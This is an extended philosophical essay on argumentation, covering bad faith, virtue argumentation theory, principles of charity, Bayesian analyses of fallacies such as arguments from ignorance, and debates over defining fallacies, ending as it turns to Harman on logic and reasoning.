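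The sceptics are also partly right that, for someone deciding what to believe, it hardly matters whether the other person is biased or lying. The selected reports support this, since the ratio was 1.2 in either case. But the difference does matter for some claims. If the brother says he was on the roof on the second of May, the client can give his word some weight, because he is unlikely to be mistaken about that. The client can give much less weight to the same claim from a practised liar.

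The difference also matters when deciding whether to keep arguing. A biased person may concede when you point out a contradiction, while a liar may produce another distraction. So there are good reasons to reserve "bad faith" for deliberate deception. People can still presume good faith, as courts presume innocence, until evidence shows otherwise.

### Can good arguers define good arguments?

Andrew Aberdein, Daniel Cohen and others developed virtue argumentation theory, which gives the arguer's character a much larger role. It studies argument through the virtues of good arguers, such as honesty, open-mindedness and intellectual courage. According to its more ambitious form, an argument is good partly because the person presenting it argues virtuously. Bondy (2015) identifies the worry that judging an argument by its author's character looks like an ad hominem attack.

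Bowell and Kingsbury object that people without the relevant virtues can present good arguments. Someone may recite a valid argument with true premises from memory, without understanding the premises, or while wrongly thinking they are false. They say such a person has given a good argument by accident.

They contrast this with knowledge. A client who correctly guesses that it rained on the second of May doesn't know that it did. According to virtue theories of knowledge, this is because the client's true belief didn't come from any intellectual virtue. A defender of virtue argumentation theory could likewise deny that accidentally sound arguments are good. But then, if an honest person and a troll posted the Monty Hall proof in the same words, they would have given two different arguments, only one of them good. Bowell and Kingsbury think this misses the important fact that one person can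 take a good argument from another and rely on it to stay good.

Defenders of the theory have responded to the objection in different ways. Aberdein argues that an arguer's character can sometimes help determine how well the premises support the conclusion. José Ángel Gascón gives up judging arguments by their authors' virtues, and thinks the theory should study what makes people good at arguing. *On What Matters For Virtue Argumentation Theory* (2014) also says the objection doesn't matter to the theory.

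In *On the Virtue-theoretic Approach to Argument Appraisal*, McKeon (2024) defends judging arguments by the arguer's virtues without disputing what Bowell and Kingsbury say about how premises support a conclusion. He points out that "good" always means good in some particular way. Using an argument can be good because the premises justify the conclusion, and good in another way because it shows the arguer's honesty or care. He thinks Bowell and Kingsbury's only mistake is treating these as rival accounts of a single kind of goodness.

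McKeon draws a comparison with a chef's knife. An expert chooses a knife because it is good for a particular cut, and the choice doesn't make it good for that cut, though the cutting may also deserve praise as a display of skill. McKeon accepts that how well premises support a conclusion is conceptually independent of the arguer's virtue, but he expects virtuous arguers to choose well-supported arguments more often than not. He also thinks that virtuous arguing is typically enough to make the use of an argument good overall, but admits that this needs evidence.

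McKeon's reply gives virtue theorists something worth studying, but it is more about how an argument is used than about the argument itself. Someone who praises an honest but muddled client and someone who praises a troll's proof may both be right, because the first is praising a person's honesty and the second is praising an argument. The proof is enough for a contestant deciding whether to swap doors, even if the person offering it is arguing in bad faith.

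## Charity in the person judging the argument

Arguers can misrepresent their own beliefs, but the people judging an argument can also misrepresent what was said. The usual safeguard against this is charity, which means interpreting a speaker as sensibly as the words and context allow. Philosophers use the name "principle of charity" for two different principles.

W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson thought that understanding anyone's speech depends on interpretive charity. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) imagines that a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each. Your friend may have mistaken one boat for the other. But if they have good eyesight and a clear view, they probably use the word "yawl" differently from you, so you charitably reinterpret the word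 instead of attributing a silly belief to them.

Charity in reconstruction is a rule for people who already understand each other's language. The rule is to choose the stronger reading that the text supports when an argument can be read in more than one way. If you break it, you still understand the speaker's language, but your criticism may be unfair. Govier (1987), in *A New Approach to Charity*, suspects that logicians respect this rule partly because interpretive charity is famous, although the connection between the two is tenuous.

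### One argument read three ways

Suppose a neighbour warns the client about the contractor: "Don't trust him, he's a liar." The neighbour doesn't say why a liar shouldn't be trusted. *The Paradox of Charity* (Lewiński, 2012) uses the same sentence to show that "liar" can mean someone who once told a lie or someone who lies habitually. The client could reconstruct the argument faithfully, as a weak version that is easy to attack (a straw man), or as a version that improves on what the neighbour said (a steel man).

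| Reading | Premise | Unstated premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw man | He once told a lie | Nobody who has ever lied deserves trust about anything | Don't believe a word he says |
| Faithful | He often lies | You shouldn't rely on the word of someone who often lies | Don't rely on his word |
| Steel man | He blamed rain for three earlier delays in dry months, and he will be paid more if you believe him now | Someone with that record and that motive is a poor source on whether rain caused a delay | Check the weather records before you accept his explanation |

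The straw man's stated premise is the easiest to defend, since almost everyone has told a lie, but it gives hardly any reason for distrust. The faithful version needs more evidence for its premise but supports its conclusion much better. Lewiński points out this trade-off, which makes "choose the strongest reading" ambiguous. Here ordinary usage settles which reading to choose, because people who call someone a liar usually mean that the person lies habitually.

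The steel man is the best of the three arguments, but the neighbour didn't make it. If the neighbour has never heard of the earlier jobs, a client who praises the neighbour for it is praising reasoning that the client supplied.

Govier's dialogue *A Dialogic Exercise* has one character for each approach. Lysis wants to know how well the arguer's own reasons support the conclusion. Charmides wants to know whether the conclusion is true, and so adds any premise that might help. Both aims are legitimate. The client needs the faithful reading to judge whether the neighbour's warning is a good argument. To judge whether its conclusion is true, the client needs the steel man and an equally strong case for the contractor, because strengthening only the neighbour's side would bias the judgment.

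The characters also discuss a remark by François Châtelet, who defended French university teachers who gave credits to "idiots" by saying there were bigger idiots in the government. Lysis says the stupidity of officials is irrelevant to academic standards. Charmides adds three premises, including one that universities needn't be more rigorous than voters, and then rejects that premise as false. Both reject the argument, but with Charmides's additions the fault is a false premise rather than a bad inference.

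As Govier explains in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, you can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". Adding "if he's a liar, you shouldn't trust him" makes the neighbour's argument valid, but gives the client nothing new to check. If interpreters always added such a premise, they would never find bad reasoning, only doubtful premises.

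### How much charity the text allows

Govier recommends "moderate charity", which means not attributing an implausible claim or a bad inference to someone unless their words, the context or your knowledge of them gives you good evidence for it. For example, the president of Atomic Energy of Canada once said that reactor waste could be buried "safely" in deep vaults. He might have meant that there was no risk at all, or only a small and acceptable one. We can't tell which from his words, so a moderately charitable reader would choose the second interpretation, which is more likely to be true.

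An argument's wording sometimes rules out the more charitable reading. During the Cold War, a newspaper columnist wrote that "two things are certain", one of which was that existing nuclear weapons would not disappear. The claim that they would not disappear in the foreseeable future is more plausible, but the word "certain" is good evidence that he meant the bolder claim. Strong charity, which interprets an argument as sensibly as possible, would still choose the weaker claim.

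Defenders of strong charity say that judging the strongest version of an argument is fair to the arguer, and also prudent, because an opponent can easily repair a weak version. Jonathan Adler adds that the strongest version tests the reasoning most severely. Govier doubts that any of these reasons holds in general. If a columnist made a bold claim to 100,000 readers, being fair to them could mean pointing out how little evidence he had for it. Testing the strongest version helps to establish whether the conclusion is true, but not what the arguer's premises were.

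Govier bases moderate charity on the purpose of argument. People who argue are normally trying to give good reasons, so a reader should assume they are until there is evidence that they aren't. This is why a reader owes no charity to a television advertisement. *Charity Principles in Philosophical Argumentation* (2025) likewise treats principles of charity as practical rules for interpreting arguments, not merely as moral or epistemic ones.

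### Too little charity and too much

*Charity for Moral Reasons?* (Stevens, 2021) argues that people usually have a moral duty to be charitable in argument. When you argue with someone, you at least appear to be exchanging reasons as equals. If you then make no effort to understand their reasons, you accept their respect without returning it, which humiliates them. You may also harm their interests, much as if you let them vote and then didn't count their vote. The duty matters most for people who have good reasons but express them badly. For example, a client who has watched the crew leave at noon on dry days may manage to say only that the story about rain "doesn't add up".

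Interpreters still need charity when they can ask people what they mean. *The Dialectical Principle of Charity* (Pruś and Sikora, 2023) makes such dialogue part of its procedure for being charitable, and Stevens also encourages interpreters to suggest readings and invite corrections. But the contractor won't think of asking unless he notices that the client's point might be better than it sounds, and the client may be unable to put it any better.

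Lewiński doubts that arguers generally owe each other this help. He sees argument as a contest that tests claims best when each side attacks the other's weak points. He also argues that charity to one side can be unfair to the other. In his example, someone says that their weekend wasn't bad because "some of us" got into a sold-out concert, and a friend asks how many. If "some" can mean one person, the speaker's premise is easy to defend and the friend looks pedantic. If it means at least three, as it usually does, the friend may have a good objection.

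An outsider judging this exchange cannot give both sides the benefit of the doubt. Lewiński therefore recommends using charity only when nothing else settles what someone meant, and deciding from the context who receives it. Stevens accepts much of this for contests between equally skilled arguers who care more about truth than victory. In other arguments, whoever is better with words may win.

Too much charity can silence people as well. Govier warns that it may lead us to look for other people and "find only ourselves". Suppose an old roofer tells a client not to start a job on a Friday because jobs that start on Fridays go badly. The client takes him to mean that the roof would stand open all weekend. This is a good reason, but the roofer meant that Fridays are unlucky.

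*Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation* (Stevens, 2025) calls this "egocentric" charity, because the client has looked for a reason that is strong from the client's own point of view. "Emic" charity means looking for what makes the argument strong from the arguer's point of view. But a client who stops there may understand the roofer perfectly and still not consider whether his belief might be true.

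Stevens recommends combining the two. The client should first find out what the roofer means, and then ask whether any of it gives the client a reason too. Perhaps the roofer remembers several Friday jobs that let in rain over the weekend. If his reasons are bad, the client can at least object to something he really said. Stevens also discusses Lockard's warning about power. Members of a majority may rewrite a minority's argument in terms they find comfortable, then demand charity for themselves when the minority criticises them.

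*Please Keep Your Charity out of My Agency* criticises another kind of charity, which explains away what people say by attributing it to causes other than their reasons. A contractor might attribute a client's complaint to stress, and so not hold it against them. That may be well meant, but it is paternalistic if the client has a real complaint and wants an answer. The chapter therefore defends a strong default policy of taking what people say at face value.

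### When not to listen with an open mind

Charity takes effort, and it can be risky. Stevens gives the example of extremists who try to immerse people in their worldview until it replaces the old one, without giving them good reasons to change. Jeremy Fantl makes a more general case against open-mindedness in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). For Fantl, engaging open-mindedly with an argument involves being willing to lose confidence in your own view if the steps seem compelling and you can't find a flaw. He thinks you sometimes shouldn't be willing, for roughly these reasons:

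1. You can know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the flaw in an argument for it.
2. If you know that the conclusion is false, you know that the argument is misleading.
3. You shouldn't be willing to let an argument change your mind if you know it is misleading.
4. Therefore, you sometimes shouldn't engage open-mindedly with an argument even though you can't find its flaw.

The first step is plausible. A child who sees an algebraic "proof" that 1 equals 2 may not notice that it divides by zero, but still knows that 1 doesn't equal 2. If the child would miss such a flaw nine times in ten, failing to find one is only weak evidence that the proof is flawless, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 (1 divided by 0.9). For an expert who would miss it one time in a hundred, the ratio would be 100. So the step applies best to people who are bad at finding flaws in the kind of argument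 they are judging.

The second step holds only while the knowledge lasts. A client may know from a gauge that it rained on the second of May, and then hear that the gauge leaks. The client can't argue that this report must be misleading because it rained, since the report may have removed the client's only good reason for believing that it did.

A practical difficulty is that people who only think they know something can reason the same way. The contractor's self-deceived brother might dismiss every unfavourable record as misleading because he "knows" that rain caused the delay. Fantl's argument doesn't justify this if the brother doesn't really know it, but he is the person least likely to notice that he doesn't.

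Fantl also has doubts about engaging closed-mindedly, partly because it can mislead someone who expects you to be open to persuasion. Sometimes it is better not to engage at all. This may be sensible, but refusing to discuss an argument doesn't show that it is bad.

### Could there be a wholly alien way of reasoning?

Interpretive charity bears more directly on whether standards of reasoning are objective, because it may limit how differently people can reason. Philosophers still study it. Sultanescu, Abreu and Belleri (2025) introduce a special issue of the journal *Topoi* on charity in language, thought and interpretation. *Dialectic, Argumentation and the Principle of Charity* (Cuevas Alvear and Jiménez, 2025) discusses the scope and limits of charity in argument from Davidson's perspective.

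Quine imagined translating a completely unfamiliar language. He thought that if a translation has people asserting obvious absurdities, the translator should first suspect the translation. Suppose a translator takes a word to mean "and", but speakers often accept a sentence formed with it while rejecting both halves. The translator should conclude that the word doesn't mean "and", not that the speakers have a strange logic.

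Davidson saw a more general problem, which is that you need to know something about what speakers believe to tell what they mean, but you can't tell much about what they believe until you know what they mean. Lewiński reports Davidson's example of Kurt, who accepts the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. If you assume that Kurt is usually right about the weather, you can work out that the sentence means it is raining. Without that assumption, the sentence might mean that the sun is shining, and Kurt might always be wrong. You therefore have to assume that you and a speaker broadly agree before you can find out where you disagree.

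Davidson uses this connection between meaning and belief against conceptual relativism. This is the view that people may have systems of concepts, or "conceptual schemes", so different that one cannot be translated into another. His argument against a wholly different scheme is roughly this:

1. A wholly different conceptual scheme would be a language that was largely true but that we could not translate at all.
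2. We cannot understand what it is for a language to be largely true without the idea of translating it into a language we know.
3. Therefore, we cannot make sense of a wholly different conceptual scheme.

Davidson reaches the first step by asking what a scheme is supposed to do. Some philosophers say that it organises the world or our experience. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, and a language that picks out the same things as ours would be at least partly translatable. Others say that a scheme fits experience. Davidson replies that fitting all the possible evidence is the same as being true.

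The second step relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth to produce statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". Here "snow is white" translates the German sentence.

Davidson writes about concepts and beliefs, but a similar point applies to reasoning. To recognise that people are reasoning, you have to see some of their beliefs as reasons for others, which means knowing roughly what those beliefs are. If nothing they said seemed to support or contradict anything else they said, you would have no grounds for calling it reasoning.

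The second step is the weak point, because we may be able to understand that there are truths we could never express. Thomas Nagel imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They would be wrong to conclude that nobody could hold true beliefs beyond their own understanding, and we might be in a similar position.

Davidson considers a related objection. Perhaps we could translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, even though nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He replies that we would then wonder whether we had understood the Saturnians when they seemed to say they were translating. We might, but if they had proved reliable about everything else for years, we would have some reason to believe them. So Davidson's argument better supports the claim that we couldn't recognise wholly alien reasoning for ourselves than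 the claim that such reasoning couldn't exist.

Even if the argument fully succeeds, it allows many smaller differences. Davidson accepts that translation can fail locally when most of it succeeds, and says that his method makes "meaningful disagreement possible". Two communities might agree about water, roofs and most of logic, but disagree about whether a dream is evidence of rain. An interpreter could translate every word of their dispute. Reported cases of different reasoning, such as the Azande's, are partial differences of this kind.

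An interpreter can sometimes attribute even a contradiction to a writer. Govier discusses an example from Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett, in which Hegel writes that a moving thing is here and not here at the same moment. Thagard and Nisbett think that a translator who removed the contradiction would not be taking Hegel seriously. They reject any rule against ever interpreting people as irrational, and ask for an evidence-based account of what people are doing when they break a standard of reasoning. Their view is compatible with a modest version of Davidson's principle, since we can recognise the contradiction only because we understand so much of the rest of Hegel's German.

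Davidson's argument therefore counts against the idea that people might share no standards of reasoning. But relativists need only a single disagreement about what counts as evidence to make their case, provided that neither side's rule is the correct one.

Broad agreement also doesn't show that the shared beliefs are true. Davidson's interpreters begin by matching a speaker's sentences to conditions that hold "in our own opinion", and they could share a mistake with the speaker. He also declines to conclude that all speakers share one conceptual scheme, because if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same. He keeps the idea of objective truth, but an interpreter can translate the dispute about dreams without learning which community is right.

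## What a fallacy is

Even a charitable reader has to conclude that some arguments are bad. Logicians use the word "fallacy" for common kinds of bad argument, roughly those that seem better than they are. People also use it for popular false beliefs, such as the belief that lightning never strikes twice, but these are not arguments.

Logicians usually divide fallacies into formal and informal. A formal fallacy has a faulty logical form, the pattern that remains when letters replace the statements in an argument. An informal fallacy has some other fault, so finding it means looking at what the argument is about or how someone is using it.

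### Affirming the consequent

The best-known formal fallacy has this form:

1. If P, then Q.
2. Q.
3. Therefore, P.

This fallacy is called "affirming the consequent" because the second premise affirms the "then" part of the first, which logicians call the consequent. A client commits it by reasoning that if rain stopped the crew, the repair would be late; the repair was late; so rain must have stopped the crew. The fallacy is easy to confuse with a valid form, in which the second premise is P and the conclusion is Q.

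The fault is obvious in an example about numbers:

1. If 6 is divisible by 4, then 6 is even.
2. 6 is even.
3. Therefore, 6 is divisible by 4.

Both premises are true and the conclusion is false. A form is valid only if no argument of that form has true premises and a false conclusion, so this one counterexample shows that the form is invalid, however many other examples have true conclusions.

Someone who seems to reason this way may still be reasoning well, despite the counterexample. Govier (1987), in *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?*, imagines someone who expects an autumn election because governments put out a lot of propaganda in the spring before one, and there has been a lot this spring. If the speaker means that an election must follow, the argument is invalid. If they mean that a coming election would explain the propaganda, it is an inference to the best explanation and may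 be quite good. In *The Fallacy Fallacy*, published in Persuasion, the philosopher Maarten Boudry makes the same point about people who see a wet street and conclude that it has probably rained.

### The same pattern, good and bad

With informal fallacies, you can often infer even less from the pattern. An argument from ignorance treats a lack of evidence against a claim as a reason to believe it. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" with "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects". The first is hopeless, but the second could be a good argument if researchers have looked carefully.

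Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, explain the difference with Bayes' theorem. Suppose you start with even odds that a drug is safe, and a trial then finds no harm. In a good trial, this finding might have a probability of 0.9 if the drug is safe and 0.1 if it is toxic:

P(safe given no harm found) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90

In a weak trial, perhaps one with only a few patients, the same finding might have a probability of 0.95 if the drug is safe and 0.8 if it is toxic:

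P(safe given no harm found) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.54

After either trial, someone can truthfully say that nobody found any side effects. But the likelihood ratio is 9 for the good trial and only about 1.2 for the weak one, which rarely gives a false alarm but misses four toxic drugs in five.

The weak trial would be much more informative if it did find harm. That finding would have a probability of 0.2 if the drug is toxic and 0.05 if it is safe, so it would raise the probability that the drug is toxic from 0.5 to 0.8. Hahn and Oaksford say that positive results are also stronger evidence than negative ones in many clinical and psychological tests. This may be why people distrust arguments from a lack of evidence.

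The ghost argument is weak because even if ghosts don't exist, nobody is likely to have proved it. The lack of a proof is therefore almost as probable without ghosts as with them. Most people also start out thinking that ghosts are very improbable.

But a lack of denials is sometimes good evidence. Hahn and colleagues imagine asking the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and hearing that Smith hasn't said he isn't. You learn almost nothing from this if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everybody has replied, Smith must be coming.

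Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. They asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate, from 0 to 10, how convincing arguments were. Arguments from more reliable sources scored 5.58 on average, and those from less reliable ones 3.21. Positive arguments scored slightly higher than negative ones, 4.53 against 4.27. The direction of these differences fits the Bayesian account, but the case for the account as a standard of good reasoning has to come from probability theory.

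The account also covers slippery-slope arguments, which oppose a step because of where it might lead. Their strength depends on how likely the result is and how bad it would be. Hahn and Oaksford compare the claim that legalising cannabis would increase heroin use with the claim that it would increase listening to reggae. Even if both were equally likely, increased heroin use would be a much stronger reason against legalisation.

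### What remains subjective

The Bayesian account does leave the starting probability, or prior, to the individual. People with different priors can therefore reach different conclusions from the same trial, as with the two clients and the weather record.

It isn't always clear what even odds are, though they may seem like the neutral place to start. Hahn and Oaksford discuss an urn of white and coloured balls in unknown proportions, where half of the coloured balls are red and half are blue. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half if you treat white and coloured as equally likely, but one third if you treat white, red and blue as equally likely.

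They deny that this means "anything goes", because people with different priors can still agree on a trial's likelihood ratio, and more evidence tends to bring their probabilities closer together. After three independent good trials that find no harm, someone who first gave the drug a 0.1 probability of being safe should now give it about 0.99, and someone who started at 0.5 should be at about 0.999. The exception is someone who starts at 0 or 1, because no evidence can change that probability.

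Hahn and Oaksford treat all of these probabilities as degrees of belief, including the 0.9 and 0.1. But people can check those two figures, for example by running the same kind of trial on drugs already known to be safe or toxic. Probability theory also determines how the numbers combine, so it is a mistake to accept a prior of 0.5 and a likelihood ratio of 9 and still conclude that the drug is only 54 per cent likely to be safe.

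Hahn and Oaksford accept that an argument may be a fallacy for one person but not for another with different priors. This follows if a fallacy is an argument that leaves its conclusion improbable, but not if it is an argument that should hardly change anyone's mind, because the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the prior.

### Begging the question

An argument begs the question when it assumes what it is supposed to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately: free speech benefits the state because the community gains when everyone can freely express their opinions. The premise restates the conclusion in different words.

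An argument whose premise restates its conclusion is valid, since the premise can't be true while the conclusion is false. But it gives anyone who doubts the conclusion no reason to change their mind, because they have the same doubt about the premise. Hahn and Oaksford use this to explain how a valid argument can be as weak as possible.

The fault isn't always visible in the words. Biro gives this example, in which an old Etonian is a former pupil of Eton, an English private school:

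1. All members of the committee are old Etonians.
2. Fortesque is a member of the committee.
3. Therefore, Fortesque is an old Etonian.

If you can establish the first premise only by checking every member, you have to find out where Fortesque went to school before you can use the premise, so the argument begs the question. But if the committee has a bylaw that admits only old Etonians, you can know the first premise without knowing anything about Fortesque, and the same argument is a good one. Biro and Siegel conclude that the premises of a good argument must be knowable independently of its conclusion.

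### The dispute over the definition

In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin complained that textbooks gave the subject a "debased, worn-out and dogmatic" treatment. He said nearly all of them defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but isn't. Later scholars doubt that this definition was so widely accepted, but most agree that it fails. It leaves out question-begging arguments, which can be valid. It also counts good inductive arguments as fallacies if they seem valid.

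The word "seems" causes another problem, because an argument that seems good to the client may not seem good to a surveyor. The same argument would then apparently be a fallacy for one but not for the other. Ralph Johnson therefore proposed in 1987 to replace this condition with frequency, so that a fallacy is a kind of bad argument people use often enough to be worth guarding against. Critics reply that "often enough" is vague. They add that we still need to know why people make some mistakes so often, and the obvious explanation is that those arguments seem good.

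Govier has a better answer, that a fallacy tends to deceive. It strikes many people as a good argument but doesn't have to fool everyone, just as a wet floor is slippery even if the person crossing it keeps their balance. So whether an argument is a fallacy depends partly on human psychology, but one person's reaction doesn't settle it. The definition also requires the argument to be worse than it seems, and judging that takes a standard of good argument beyond how it strikes people.

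Douglas Walton keeps the idea that fallacies seem good, but adds conditions about the conversation. In his 1995 definition, a fallacy

1. is an argument, or at least purports to be one;
2. falls short of some standard of correctness;
3. occurs in a dialogue;
4. has a semblance of correctness; and
5. seriously obstructs the goal of the dialogue.

This explains why a threat can be acceptable in a wage negotiation but not in a discussion of whether a drug is safe. Walton also distinguished fallacies, which people use to deceive, from honest mistakes, which he called blunders. By that distinction, if the contractor and his self-deceived brother gave the same bad argument about the rain, only the contractor would have committed a fallacy. It seems simpler to say that both arguments have the same fault and only the contractor is dishonest.

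Pragma-dialecticians define a fallacy as a breach of their rules for critical discussion. On this definition a fallacy doesn't have to be an argument or seem good, so refusing to defend a claim can count as one. Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, object that candidates in a presidential debate are trying to win votes, not to resolve their disagreement, so most of what they do would break the rules even when it is reasonable. They also point out that people can reason badly alone. A client alone at home might conclude that a contractor caused a leak merely because it began after his visit, and that mistake has nothing to do with a discussion. Such solitary mistakes are a problem for Walton's third condition too.

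These definitions partly reflect different interests. Someone who runs debates needs a word for unfair moves, while someone deciding what to believe needs a word for misleading arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the traditional list as a hodgepodge that built up over centuries, and doubts that it is based on a single conception of good argument. That is a good reason not to expect a neat definition, but the individual arguments on the list may still be flawed.

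### Massey on proving invalidity

The logician Gerald Massey argued that there can be no adequate theory of fallacies at the present stage of logic. Govier sets out his argument roughly like this:

1. All fallacies are invalid arguments.
2. So, to show that an argument is a fallacy, you must first show that it is invalid.
3. There is no formally adequate way to show that an argument is invalid.
4. Therefore, there is no adequate theory of fallacies.

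Massey allows one exception to the third step. If an argument actually has true premises and a false conclusion, it is plainly invalid. Otherwise, he thinks, showing that an argument is invalid is very different from showing that it is valid. To show that it is valid, you only need to translate it correctly into some sound logical system and prove it there. If the proof fails, the argument may still be valid under a better translation or in a system nobody has invented yet.

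An argument can have an invalid form and still be valid. Krabbe's *Can we ever pin one down to a formal fallacy?* gives an example. Everyone does whatever Simon does, and everyone is doing a handspring, so Simon is doing a handspring. If the first premise is translated as "if Simon does something, everyone does it", the argument affirms the consequent. But it is valid, because "everyone" includes Simon and the conclusion therefore follows from the second premise alone.

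Krabbe nevertheless rejects Massey's third step. He uses one of Massey's own examples:

1. If Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, then Pittsburgh is not.
2. Pittsburgh is not the capital of Pennsylvania.
3. Therefore, Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania.

Both premises and the conclusion are true, so Massey's exception doesn't apply. But if Philadelphia were the capital, both premises would still be true and the conclusion would be false. Since this is possible, the premises don't guarantee the conclusion, and the argument itself is invalid, whatever system someone translates it into.

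This relies on an informal judgement about what is possible, and Massey could object to that. But it is hard to doubt that Pennsylvania could have had a different capital, and proofs of validity also rely on informal judgements, since someone has to decide whether the translation is faithful to the original argument. Govier adds that people can recognise some valid arguments before logicians have a formal proof. For example, "John took a walk by the river, so John took a walk" was valid long before Donald Davidson showed how to translate it into standard logic.

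Govier also rejects the first step, because begging the question is a fallacy but need not be invalid. Massey's point is a useful warning against dismissing an argument just because one translation of it has an invalid form. It doesn't show that we can never know an argument is invalid, and it has little to do with whether a weak drug trial is good evidence.

### Useful shortcuts and the Fallacy Fork

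In *Errors of Reasoning* (2013), John Woods argues that many traditional fallacies are useful shortcuts for people with limited time and information. Someone who gets one leaky roof from a builder may decide never to hire that builder again. One roof is a small sample, but there are plenty of other builders, and surveying past customers would take time. Woods thinks it may be easier to make such mistakes and correct them later than to learn rules for avoiding them.

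Woods may be right that the shortcut is a sensible policy. But one bad roof is weak evidence that all of the builder's roofs leak, and anyone who claims it as proof is mistaken. Even on Woods's account, people need some way to tell when a shortcut has led to an error, or they could not correct it.

Boudry and colleagues make the most ambitious case against the concept of a fallacy with a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. If you define a fallacy strictly, as an argument presented as proving its conclusion or making it very probable, such arguments are clearly bad but hardly anyone uses them. If you loosen the definition to fit what people actually say, you find many examples, but many are reasonable.

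One of their cases is *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"), which infers that one event caused another because it came first. Almost nobody thinks coming first is enough by itself. Someone who feels sick a few hours after eating a mushroom has good reason to suspect the mushroom, because some mushrooms are poisonous and poison causes nausea. The order of events is the same when someone takes a homeopathic pill and recovers from a cold three days later, but they have much less reason to credit the pill, because colds usually go away anyway and the pill has no plausible way of working.

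Their dilemma has some support from the classroom. Boudry (2026), in *Why Fallacies Don’t Exist (except in textbooks)*, recalls asking students to find fallacies in newspapers and political debates. The students began to see fallacies everywhere, but most of their examples turned out not to be fallacies on closer inspection. Boudry had trouble finding clear examples himself and eventually dropped the assignment. He also complains that critics who say fallacies are everywhere rarely offer examples.

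Govier gave an example of a real fallacy in reply to Maurice Finocchiaro, who argued in 1981 that textbooks contain too few of them. Her example is a chain letter that promises luck to anyone who sends out twenty copies within 96 hours. According to the letter, Constantine Black had twenty copies sent and won two million dollars in a lottery a few days later, while Doris Merchild didn't believe the letter and died nine days after receiving it. Such stories are the letter's only evidence that obeying it brings good luck and ignoring it brings bad luck. Govier argues that no reasonably charitable reading can make this a good argument, because the letter is plainly meant to make readers believe that it caused these events.

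The chain letter shows that a realistic argument can be clearly bad without claiming to be a deductive proof, though one example doesn't show that fallacies are common. Lotteries have winners whether or not anyone posts letters, and the writer could have picked suitable stories from a huge number of recipients. An argument like this goes wrong by treating very weak evidence as strong.

Boudry and colleagues could accept all this and still say that the name "post hoc" doesn't tell us which arguments are bad. They would be right, since the mushroom argument has the same name. But their own examples show that there are often other ways to tell. They accept a sceptic's argument that satanic cults have not been murdering babies, because such murders would very probably have left bodies or reports of missing children. They reject a creationist's argument from gaps in the fossil record, because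 fossils form so rarely that there would be gaps even if evolution were true. Both are arguments from ignorance, but only the sceptic's points to a lack of evidence that we should expect to have found.

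## Whether fallacies show that some standards are not subjective

Most people can remember accepting a bad argument in all sincerity and finding out later that it was bad. This experience suggests a short argument against the idea that reasonableness is just a matter of opinion:

1. If every standard of reasoning were merely subjective, no inference that a person sincerely accepts could be a mistake.
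2. Some inferences that people sincerely accept are mistakes.
3. Therefore, not every standard of reasoning is merely subjective.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise.

### Which views the argument defeats

The first premise is true of subjectivism, which holds that reasoning is good for whoever accepts it. Suppose the client affirms the consequent, concluding that rain must have stopped the crew because the repair was late. If the client sincerely accepts this reasoning, then on this view it is good for them. Even if they change their mind tomorrow, they can't truly say "I was reasoning badly yesterday", because they accepted the reasoning at the time.

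A more careful subjectivist can appeal to what people would accept on reflection, and say that the client has made a mistake if further thought would lead them to reject the inference. A relativist can also allow for mistakes, by saying that people reason badly when they break the rules of their own epistemic system, just as a chess player can sincerely make an illegal move. Both can therefore accept the second premise without believing in an objective standard.

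| View | What counts as a mistake | What would refute the view |
|---|---|---|
| Simple subjectivism | Nothing the person now sincerely accepts | One sincerely accepted mistake |
| Reflective subjectivism | What the person would reject on reflection | A mistake that survives the person's reflection |
| Relativism | What breaks the rules of the person's epistemic system | A mistake in the rules themselves |

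So the argument as it stands applies only to the first view. Reflective subjectivism has a different problem, which is that it needs an account of what reflection is. If reflection only means thinking for longer, some people will become more attached to a bad argument. If it means thinking well, for example by looking for counterexamples, the view relies on an unexplained standard of good thinking.

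Relativism is harder to refute this way, because showing that members of a group commit fallacies by the group's own rules does not show that the rules are wrong.

### Does the second premise beg the question?

A simple subjectivist will ask who decides that an inference is a mistake. If it is a mistake only because logicians disapprove of it, the second premise assumes that their opinion counts for more than the client's, which is the point in dispute.

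But a counterexample does more than express disapproval. The client's inference has the same form as the earlier argument that 6 is divisible by 4, and nobody can sort six roof tiles into piles of four with none left over. Anyone who believes that this form never leads from truths to a falsehood is therefore wrong, and would still be wrong if everyone agreed with them.

The subjectivist could reply that truth also depends on acceptance, so that 6 is divisible by 4 for people who think it is. This claim is much bolder than the original, and it doesn't help anyone with the tiles. A better reply is to admit that the form is invalid but deny that this makes it wrong to reason that way. Validity is a relation between statements, and it takes a further step to conclude anything about how people ought to think.

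### From logical facts to rules for thinking

Gilbert Harman drew attention to this gap in *Change in View* (1986). Suppose the client believes that the crew worked on the second of May, and that if they did, the site diary mentions it. These beliefs entail that the diary mentions the work. The client then opens the diary and finds a blank page. The client shouldn't now believe that the diary mentions the work. It would be better to give up one of the earlier beliefs, and their logical relation doesn't settle which.

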